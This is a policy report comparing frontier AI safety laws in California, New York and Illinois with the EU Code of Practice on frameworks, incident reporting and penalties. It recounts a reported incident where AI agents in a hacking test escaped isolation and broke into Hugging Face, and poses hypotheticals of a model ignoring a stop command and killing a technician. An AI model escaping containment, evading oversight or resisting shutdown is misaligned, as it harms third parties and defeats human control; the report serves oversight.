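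The rule-making power needs a guiding standard, and the criteria in section 22757.14(b) of SB 53 would work. Without the last sentence, raising the threshold to 10^27 would release a developer from its duties on an older model that millions of people might still be using. A legislature that wants to stay aligned with its neighbours should also bar the agency from changing the threshold before they do, since one state acting alone would leave developers with two thresholds to work with.

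## Safety frameworks and model reports that satisfy several regulators

The main duty of a company above the thresholds is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Legislatures have changed this duty less than any other when copying it, mainly because each one lets the company decide what to commit to in the framework. A company can therefore satisfy several regulators with one framework, though the frameworks that a regulator accepts from different companies can have little in common.

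### Ten topics and a few changed words

In California, New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer's framework must cover how it deals with:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the results;
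4. reviewing those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
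10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets round oversight.

None of the ten covers how much risk the company is willing to accept. Even so, a legal duty improves on voluntary promises. A study cited in an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies kept their earlier pledges unevenly and did worst on securing model weights.

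SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Anthropic, which supported the law, rightly argues that it stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, though a company can still abandon a commitment if it publishes and justifies the change.

California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A company could perhaps describe its approach by stating its principles, but a description of how it handles a topic should cover what its staff do. METR (2026), which compares the state laws with the European code, also reads New York's version as more demanding.

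A framework written for New York will satisfy the other two states, so a developer needs only one. But California can penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks, so each firm commitment a developer adds for New York is another it could be penalized for breaking in California. Company lawyers may respond by writing long descriptions that promise very little.

Illinois made two changes to the reporting rules that a legislature copying them could easily overlook. The act requires a machine-readable format for the risk summaries in the transparency report, but not for the framework. It doesn't define "machine-readable", so a company can't be sure whether an ordinary web page is enough or the state expects structured data. Illinois also staggered its dates. From January 2027, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but the duty to have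 a framework starts a year later. California already requires one, so the gap should make little difference. If a state copied these dates and no other law required a framework, companies would have an excuse to report nothing for a year.

### What Europe asks for

The European Code of Practice calls for two documents. The *Safety and Security Framework* covers the company's whole process for managing systemic risk. The *Safety and Security Model Report* must justify the company's conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable, and the company must give it to the European AI Office before putting the model on the EU market.

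CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk under the code. But they must define it in advance, in measurable tiers based on what a model can do, so that they can't relax it just before a release.

The public sees much less of these documents than of their American counterparts. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. CSET points out that even then, they need to publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU regulator receives the full documents, whereas agencies under the state laws receive little beyond the main documents, which are public.

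Several groups have tried to match the two sets of requirements. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, collects passages from companies' public documents that relate to each safety measure in the code. The mapping is a useful index, but it uses the code's third draft and doesn't judge whether a passage would satisfy the measure.

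METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53. Giving the code priority makes sense for a real company too, because it covers more risks and asks for reasons that the state laws don't require.

### One developer's documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, is a single text with two legal functions (OpenAI, 2026). In California it is the company's frontier AI framework, and in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller framework prepared under the code. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both the European term and California's "catastrophic risk", and it places the autonomous crimes in California's definition under loss of control.

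Even with a shared text, OpenAI needs separate arrangements for California and the EU. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, so material changes to the document go to that board as well as to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The merged text has some weak spots. It describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the state laws also count serious injuries, though the word "including" probably leaves room for them. It sets out capability tiers for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach "exploratory". The full version held by the AI Office may contain more.

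On outside assessment, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. That is arguably enough for California, where a company must describe its approach, but it would be thin for New York, where a company must describe in detail how it handles outside assessment. OpenAI may well have to expand the passage once New York's law takes effect in January.

The other main document is the *system card* (or *model card*), which companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. The tables below show where a large developer's documents go, leaving aside incident reports.

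| Developer's document | Three state laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published on the developer's website, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office; a public summary in some cases |
| System card | Counts as the transparency report if it contains the required items | Can supply part of the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office |
| Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Confidential, to the state agency | No matching quarterly filing |

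| Regulator | What the developer must add | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | Office of Emergency Services gets the quarterly summary | Framework and transparency report |
| New York | More detail on the ten topics; ownership disclosure | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus a list of registered developers |
| Illinois | Machine-readable risk summaries; ownership disclosure; audit report from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency; the attorney general also gets the redacted audit report | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report and a summary |
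| European Union | Reasons for accepting the remaining risk; assessment of manipulation; updates to the Model Report | European AI Office | Summaries, in some cases |

New York's first column could get longer, because the state's AI office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which they now only have to publish.

All three states let a developer redact material where this is necessary to keep its trade secrets, to protect the public, its own systems or US national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full text for five years. A country that copied the rule word for word would let companies withhold text to protect US national security but not its own. The rule covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it gives no express right to redact the quarterly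 summary, and companies will probably keep that summary short as a result.

### The system-card clause

All three state laws let a developer publish its transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card. Without this clause, a company would have to publish a second document on the same day with much the same content, and readers would have to check whether the two agreed. The clause also lets companies keep their own format, which makes it easier for the next state to copy the duty without adding any work.

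In Illinois, a system card counts as compliance with the paragraphs that list the required contents, but the machine-readable rule is in a separate paragraph. A company that relies on its system card must therefore still make its risk summaries machine-readable.

The European code has a similar but narrower rule. According to *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), a company's Model Report may refer to information the company has already given the AI Office. The rule doesn't cover documents filed with California. The state laws don't accept documents filed with another state or with the EU either. They accommodate only federal rules. Under each, a developer can comply, at least on incident reports, by meeting a federal standard that the state's agency has designated.

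This matters little for public documents, since one web page can serve everyone. The benefit would come with confidential filings, above all the internal-use summaries that three state agencies will receive from January. A fourth state could add this clause:

> A developer meets a duty to publish or transmit a document under this Act if, by the same deadline, it publishes or transmits a document prepared for another government that contains all the information this Act requires, with an index showing where each item appears. A document transmitted in confidence has the same protection from disclosure as the document it replaces.

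Under the clause, the fourth state would accept paperwork prepared for another government, but its officials could still find the document inadequate. Its legislature would therefore give up much less than it would under an equivalence clause. The index is there because a Model Report written for Brussels could be long, and a small state agency shouldn't have to search it for the two pages it needs.

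The second sentence deals with public records. California's exemption lists particular kinds of report, and a European Model Report filed with the state is not clearly one of them, so a cautious company would still write a separate document for California.

Agencies can align some requirements without new legislation. New York and Illinois must approve any departure from quarterly filing. If they agreed on the same dates and template, a developer could send one summary to all three states.

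### The Hiroshima reporting framework

An international format for this kind of reporting already exists. In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies, under Japan's presidency, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework in which organisations describe how they manage risk, and it publishes their answers in full.

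Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD now lists 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 published in 2026 up to 19 November. About half of the 2026 reports came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version of its reporting framework, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. It named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use the new version (OECD, 2026), but only about 20 of them had a report on the site by 19 November. Amazon, which reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral were among those that did not.

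A legislature could not simply accept a Hiroshima report in place of its own documents. The OECD doesn't check the answers, and it warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework. The form also has to suit both users of AI and the few companies that build frontier models, so it is unlikely to produce the detail that a safety regulator needs on weapons or loss of control. But every model developer gets the same questions, whereas the state laws only list topics. Agencies that want comparable frameworks could also use a standard set of questions.

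### Same headings, different contents

Critics of the framework duty can argue that companies' documents share headings but cannot be compared, because each company sets its own criteria for risk. The evidence mostly supports them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

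Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a commitment.

These scores should be read with some caution because the researchers measured young policies against industries with decades of practice, and checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. They also did the work before SB 53 took effect.

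The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to assessing the frameworks companies now publish under that law. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute found that all five had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. So the laws seem to have encouraged longer documents without making them much easier to compare.

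The institute gave Mistral an F and urged it to publish a full framework. Mistral had supported the European code, which rarely requires publication, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has a weak framework, a good one that it keeps private, or none.

A company can also choose which of its promises are legally binding. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has since retreated from that policy's commitments on pausing. If SB 53 does not cover the policy, Anthropic had no legal duty to publish a justification for the change.

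California's attorney general could dispute this, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy arguably fits that definition. A new statute could settle the question by binding a company to every safety policy it publishes, but companies would then have a reason to publish fewer. Binding only the designated framework is probably better. The rule against materially misleading statements already covers what a frontier developer tells the public, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

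Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits will help, but METR reads the state's act as requiring auditors to check only whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. On that reading, a developer with a vague framework could easily pass.

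A drafter can make frameworks easier to compare and to audit without telling companies what level of risk to accept. One more sentence after the ten topics would do much of the work:

> For each category of catastrophic risk, the framework shall state the capability that triggers additional safeguards, the test the developer uses to detect it, the safeguards that follow, and the person who may stop a release.

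A framework with these four items would still satisfy California, New York and Illinois, so developers could keep a common text. They would probably resist the addition because it would add to what they can be penalized for. They would find it harder to call the request impractical, since Stelling, Murray and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median.

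Asking each company for a numerical limit on the risk it accepts would be premature. The same calculation gives 75% for governance, such as who makes decisions, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. A legislature that demanded a probability of catastrophe now would probably get numbers that nobody could check.

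## Incident reports: triggers, deadlines and formats

A framework describes how a company plans to manage danger, and officials learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong despite those plans. The three state laws use the same words to define which events require a report. They differ on when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and who receives the report, so a drafter who copies "the incident-reporting duty" is copying several separate choices.

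| Part of the duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same | Any serious incident |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
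| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Required fields | Four | Four | Three of the four | Seven at first, more later |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
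| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Public access | Exempt from the records law | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential under the AI Act |

The state columns follow the statutes because the commentaries contain mistakes, including CSIS's 15-day deadline for Illinois. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* adds loss of property to one of the triggers and says New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. Neither is in the current statutes' reporting rules.

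The European deadlines depend on the type of harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

These numbers are in the code. The AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay", so a legislature that copied the act alone would have no fixed deadline.

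### Starting the clock

California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Discovery could mean when staff notice something wrong, or when they establish that it meets the legal definition, which might be weeks later.

New York names two starting points for its 72-hour deadline, joined by "or". A company that has good reason to suspect an incident on Monday and confirms it the following Monday could argue that the 72 hours run from the second Monday. Legislators surely meant the earlier date, since the reasonable-belief clause would otherwise have very little effect, but they could have added "whichever is earlier". Illinois uses reasonable belief alone, and its wording is the best of the three to copy.

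A worse defect is that the 24-hour rule may not apply until someone has been hurt. It covers *critical safety incidents* that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. If a model escapes its developer's control and starts interfering with a hospital's equipment, the developer has no clear duty to warn anyone until a patient is hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer. Any responsible company would call the police, but the law should still require it to.

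The 24-hour warning also goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the emergency, such as the police, so the state's AI office may not learn of the incident until the ordinary deadline. In California and New York, the ordinary duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a company might argue that calling the police replaces the ordinary report. A new statute could fix these problems by applying the 24-hour rule to any event involving a frontier model that puts life in imminent danger, and by requiring companies to send the AI office a copy of the warning.

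### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose someone steals the weights of a frontier model sold in Europe and all three states, and its developer has signed the European code.

| Time | What the developer knows | California, New York and Illinois | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Someone copied a large file over the weekend | Nothing due | Nothing due yet |
| Monday 15:00 | The file held the model's weights | Nothing due, because nobody is hurt | Five-day clock starts |
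| Thursday 15:00 | No sign that anyone has used the weights | Nothing due, though 72 hours have passed | Report in preparation |
| Saturday 15:00 | No change | Nothing due | First report due |
| Day 16 | No change | Nothing due, though California's 15 days have passed | Investigation continues |
| Day 40 | Criminals used the model to attack a hospital, and a patient died | Clocks start: 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | Ten-day clock starts for the death |

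None of the four state triggers fits the theft itself. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. No catastrophe has happened, the developer has not lost control in a way that hurt anyone, and the deception came from a human thief. State officials would hear about the theft almost six weeks late, too late to use the information to warn hospitals. Even then, the developer's lawyers could dispute whether the death "results" from the theft.

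The European duty is a little weaker than the table suggests. The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm listed in the act, such as a death, and theft of weights is not on the list. The code adds it, but a developer that refused to sign the code could argue that a theft with no known consequences isn't a serious incident.

New York's repealed trigger would probably have covered this theft. According to an article in the National Law Review, it included theft or escape of model weights, critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model, with no injury required. The event did have to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, a condition that JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* still describes as the law. The March 2026 rewrite kept the deadline but replaced this trigger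 with California's narrower list, though the trigger matters more than the deadline.

A high trigger has advantages, but it could leave those who need to prepare for misuse of a stolen model unaware of the theft. An emergency agency can do little about a burglary, the company has every reason to call the FBI, and officials who receive only grave reports will read them. But a stolen model cannot be recovered like a stolen car, and whoever has it can remove its safeguards. Hospitals, utilities and other state agencies are among those who need to prepare, and the FBI may not tell them.

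### The Hugging Face hack

The California trigger had its first real test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. Narayan describes how the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

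This is plainly right for the first three triggers, since nobody died or was injured and there was no catastrophe. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, is a closer call. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exception may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking and did not plan for the agents to escape the test. It is harder to say whether agents that exploit an overlooked channel have deceived anyone. California evidently thought the definition wasn't met, but from January, officials in New York and Illinois will apply the same words and might disagree.

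California then got its information more slowly. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in early October for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A company can break other laws without triggering SB 53's reporting requirement, but it is still odd for a state to sue over an event that was too minor to report under it.

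The European code might not have done better. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting breaches, including cyberattacks, but the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The state laws cover a model from the start of training. A good trigger would combine the European list of events with the state laws' coverage of unreleased models.

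Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among the things California still has to do. The simplest way would be to widen the definition of "critical safety incident", but a state that did this alone would spoil the comparison with other states' figures. A fourth state could leave the shared definition untouched and add a separate category:

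> A frontier developer shall also report, on the same form and by the same deadline, each of the following security events, even if the event harms no one: (a) a person copies or alters a frontier model's weights without the developer's permission; (b) a frontier model gains access to a computer system without the system owner's permission, and the developer did not intend it to. The Agency shall count security events separately from critical safety incidents.

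Part (b) could produce a steady flow of reports. Duball describes OpenAI disclosing more rogue agent activity after the July hack. An agency with few staff might want to limit part (b) to systems protected by a password or similar control, so that an agent reading a web page against the site's terms wouldn't count.

### One death after a loss of control

In the second case the same laws apply, but the developer uses the model in its own robotics laboratory. At noon on Monday the model ignores a command to stop and keeps a machine running, and the machine kills a technician. Two hours later, staff have good reason to think the model was at fault and still haven't managed to shut it down. At hour 30, engineers rule out mechanical failure.

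| Hours after the death | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing yet; the Illinois, New York and European clocks start |
| 26 | Warning to an appropriate authority under all three state laws, because the model is still running |
| 30 | Nothing; New York's second clock starts, and arguably California's |
| 74 | Illinois report, to both offices; New York report on the safe reading |
| 102 | New York report, if the clock runs from the engineers' finding |
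| 242 | First European report |
| 362 | California report, if "discovering" means having good reason to believe |
| 390 | California report, if it means confirming |

One death is enough here because the third trigger, loss of control, requires only "death or bodily injury". The 50-person test doesn't apply because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. If the model had obeyed careless instructions and killed the technician as a result, there would have been no loss of control, so none of the three states would have required a report. The EU would still have required one within ten days.

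None of the statutes defines "loss of control". The model might evade the control of its developer, as in this case, or of a customer using it. The definition of catastrophic risk covers both, but the incident definition mentions neither. Joint guidance from the three agencies could settle whether both count as incidents more easily than three amendments could.

Federal workplace rules would still require the company to report the death within eight hours, but the report would go to inspectors who look for hazards such as missing machine guards and have no particular reason to ask about an AI model.

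### Short and long deadlines

The argument for a long deadline is that reports will be more accurate. In the first three days, engineers are trying to contain the problem, and what they write may be wrong. A regulator who receives hasty reports must correct them later, and a company that fears liability will have its lawyers draft every sentence.

This argument is weaker for the state laws than for most reporting rules. The report needs only a few facts, and the developer can amend it. An honest mistake carries little legal risk, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time. Two weeks without a report could also do harm, because a flaw in one developer's model may well exist in its rivals' models.

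Short deadlines cause problems when the trigger is low. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data, which produces many reports of small mistakes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. Frontier AI laws, by contrast, have a very high trigger and cover few companies, so the volume of reports is unlikely to be a problem.

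Cybersecurity rules often avoid choosing between early and complete reports by requiring them in stages. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a company sends a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The European AI code similarly calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The state laws get the first stage right but don't require the later ones. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report, but nobody has to explain what caused the incident, the information other developers most need.

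California's 15-day deadline may matter less than it seems. JD Supra expects companies to build their incident procedures around New York's deadline, and a developer that has already written a report for New York has no reason to withhold it from California for another 12 days, though it may do so. A fourth state should therefore copy the Illinois clock and the 72-hour deadline, and require a fuller report on the cause and remedy within 30 days. Neither step would conflict with existing state law.

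### What happened with data breaches and cyberattacks

American data breach laws show how a reporting duty can diverge as states copy it. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people that their personal data had been stolen, and by 2018, when Alabama and South Dakota followed, all 50 states had one. The laws had no common drafter, and each legislature adjusted the text. Colorado and Florida give companies 30 days to send notices and Texas gives them 60, while other states only forbid unreasonable delay. Some states excuse a company from sending notices if harm is unlikely, but California doesn't.

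Companies can comply with different deadlines by meeting the shortest one, but a single notice cannot satisfy laws whose required contents conflict. California requires data breach notices to include a general description of what happened, while Massachusetts forbids companies from describing the nature of the breach in the notice they send to residents. A company with customers in both states therefore has to write two letters. Adding a field to a common AI incident form does little harm, provided that no state bans what another requires.

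Federal rules on reporting cyberattacks are also inconsistent. A 2022 statute created a council, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to coordinate them. The council's 2023 inventory found 45 rules in force at 22 agencies and seven more proposed. The rules differed in what starts the reporting period as well as in how long it lasts. Banks have 36 hours from determining that a serious incident has occurred, while listed companies have four business days from deciding that an incident is material to investors.

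The council recommended a model definition, deadline and form, but left each agency to decide whether to use them. A Senate bill to set up a committee to harmonise cybersecurity rules died when that Congress ended. The 2022 statute also ordered a general reporting rule for critical infrastructure, with reports due within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. The cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a rule in 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. An inventory is useful, but agencies that already have forms and databases rarely replace them just because someone has published a better one. New York and Illinois do not yet have a year's worth of old forms, so now is the easiest time for them to agree on a shared one.

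Financial regulators tried a more modest approach. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the largest economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures. It standardises the fields and their definitions, has a machine-readable version, and groups the information into details of the report, the incident, its impact and its closure. Each authority keeps its own triggers and deadlines and can leave out many of the fields. Sharing a format while keeping separate triggers and deadlines is sensible for AI too, since a company's software can fill in the same fields whenever a report is due.

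The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, most of them optional, and builds on an earlier OECD definition of an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The OECD also defines an *AI hazard*, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which would suit near misses such as the stolen weights. But the framework is meant for every kind of AI, from hiring software to self-driving cars. Because it has no fields for the facts that matter most in frontier AI incidents, such as whether a model evaded its developer's monitoring, it is more useful as a source of field names than as a reporting form.

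In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would report once, and the system would pass the information to the authorities responsible under each of five laws, including NIS2 and the data protection law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve the proposal, and ENISA would then have 18 months to build the system. It would not initially cover serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models, so a developer hit by a cyberattack could still have to report separately to the AI Office.

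### One form for three states

Each of the three state laws requires an agency to set up a reporting mechanism with the same four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Illinois omits internal use from the required contents of a developer's own report, but a form with all four fields satisfies all three states. The form below has a second part for the additional information the European code calls for in a first report, which a developer can leave blank when reporting only to American agencies.

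**Frontier AI incident report**

| Field | What to enter | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Date | Date of the incident, or the best estimate; end date if it is over | All three states, EU |
| 2. Why it qualifies | Tick one or more: (a) access to, alteration or theft of weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; (b) harm from a catastrophic risk that came to pass; (c) loss of control causing death or bodily injury; (d) deception of the developer. Add a sentence of explanation | All three states |
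| 3. What happened | A short and plain statement | All three states |
| 4. Internal use | Whether the developer was using the model internally: yes, no or not yet known | California, New York |
| 5. Status | First, amended or final report; when staff first suspected an incident and when they confirmed it | None, but it fixes the deadline |
| 6. Model | Name and version | EU |
| 7. Harm | What harm resulted, and to whom | EU |
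| 8. Sequence | The events that led to it, and the evidence of the model's part | EU |
| 9. Response | What the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that authorities do | EU |

Company lawyers will like field 5 least, because it records whether the report is late. It is worth keeping, since without it an agency can't tell a prompt report from a late one. Tick boxes in field 2 make the states' figures easier to add together than free text would.

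The agencies can adopt this form without new legislation. New York's office could use its rule-making power to make the second part compulsory. If it does, reusing the European fields would help, because OpenAI and the other developers that have signed the European code must be ready to collect those facts anyway.

### Reporting channels and confidentiality

California's channel has been open for some time. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal, run by the Office of Emergency Services, where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially. Developers also submit their summaries of internal-use risk there. Under the act, officials must review every report from a developer but "may" review those from the public, so an outside researcher's report of a rogue agent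 could go unread.

New York is less far along. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee incident reporting, according to EconoTimes. The office's registration portal has been open since 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and the governor announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). If a developer discovers an incident on 1 January, its report is due on 4 January, so the office needs a working, staffed channel for incidents from that day. Illinois starts on the same date and has to route each report to two offices.

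Because the triggers are the same, a developer whose model all three laws cover will normally have to report an incident to all three states. Sharing between those states' agencies therefore adds little beyond a check that each one received the report. Sharing matters much more to the other 47 states, which have no reporting law and depend on someone passing the warning on. New York's wider discretion to share helps those states, and its act suggests that its office weigh factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" the danger to trade secrets and security before they send anything.

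Incident reports can lose some of their protection from public disclosure when they go to other agencies or states. California's public-records exemption covers a report submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, so it doesn't clearly protect a 24-hour warning to a county sheriff or a report sent from New York, though the general exemption for police investigations might. New York protects any report that its office sends to another government body, but only under New York's records law. If the report went to Ohio, a journalist there would request it under Ohio's law. A state that wants other states to send it warnings should exempt any incident report it receives from another government, even if it has no frontier AI law.

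The public will see only yearly totals, because agencies must anonymise and aggregate the incident information in their reports. The first reports follow the same staggered dates as the recommendations on thresholds, starting with California's in January 2027. Because there are so few developers, an agency that reviewed two incidents may find it hard to describe them without identifying the company, and may publish little more than the number.

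## Penalties, enforcers and territorial reach

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same wording to set deadlines for reporting incidents, but each state needs its own agency to receive documents, someone entitled to sue, a penalty, a way to learn of breaches, and a *nexus* (the connection to its territory that lets its law apply to a company or model).

| Element | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
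|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on a breach | Attorney general | Attorney general; the AI office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency agency for registration | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | None |
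| Share of the regulator's costs | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, with a right to sue | None in the act | Yes, without one | A separate EU directive |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Stated only for registration | Models on the EU market |

### What a breach costs

In all three states the attorney general enforces the main duties through civil actions, and penalties depend on the severity of the violation. Another state could easily copy this choice of enforcer, because every state has an attorney general with a staff of lawyers. In many other countries the attorney general mainly advises the government, so their legislatures would have to name a regulator instead.

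A large developer that misses one incident report faces at most $3 million in penalties across the three states if it has not broken any of the laws before. If it has broken all of them before, the maximum is $7 million: $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two.

New York and Illinois set a higher penalty cap for "subsequent" violations but don't explain what makes a violation subsequent. Suppose a developer fails to send all four summaries of internal-use risk due in a year. California could seek $4 million. New York and Illinois could each seek $10 million if the second, third and fourth omissions count as subsequent violations, but only $4 million if a court must find one violation before the higher cap applies. The total for the three states is $24 million under the first reading and $12 million under the second. A new statute could settle this with a one-sentence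 definition.

Even the higher total is modest for most of these companies. A repeat penalty of $7 million is 1.4% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.014% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

European fines are much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can also fine a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model, and require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The three state acts give their agencies no such powers.

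A fine set as a percentage of revenue is easier to copy than a fixed sum because it needs no currency conversion and keeps up with inflation. But if ten states each claimed 3% of worldwide revenue for the same breach, the total would be 30%. A state that prefers a percentage should apply it to revenue from customers in that state.

### Smaller developers

The penalty sections of all three acts name only large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. The daily penalty for failing to register applies to "any person" in the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, but only large developers have to register. In all three states, a developer of any size that opts to follow a federal incident standard and falls short commits a "violation", but the penalty sections set no amount for a smaller developer's violation.

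The exception is in California's Labor Code, where employees can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. Otherwise the reading holds. A company with revenue of $480 million that concealed a death caused by a model it had lost control of would owe nothing under the three penalty sections, but the same company with revenue of $501 million could owe $3 million.

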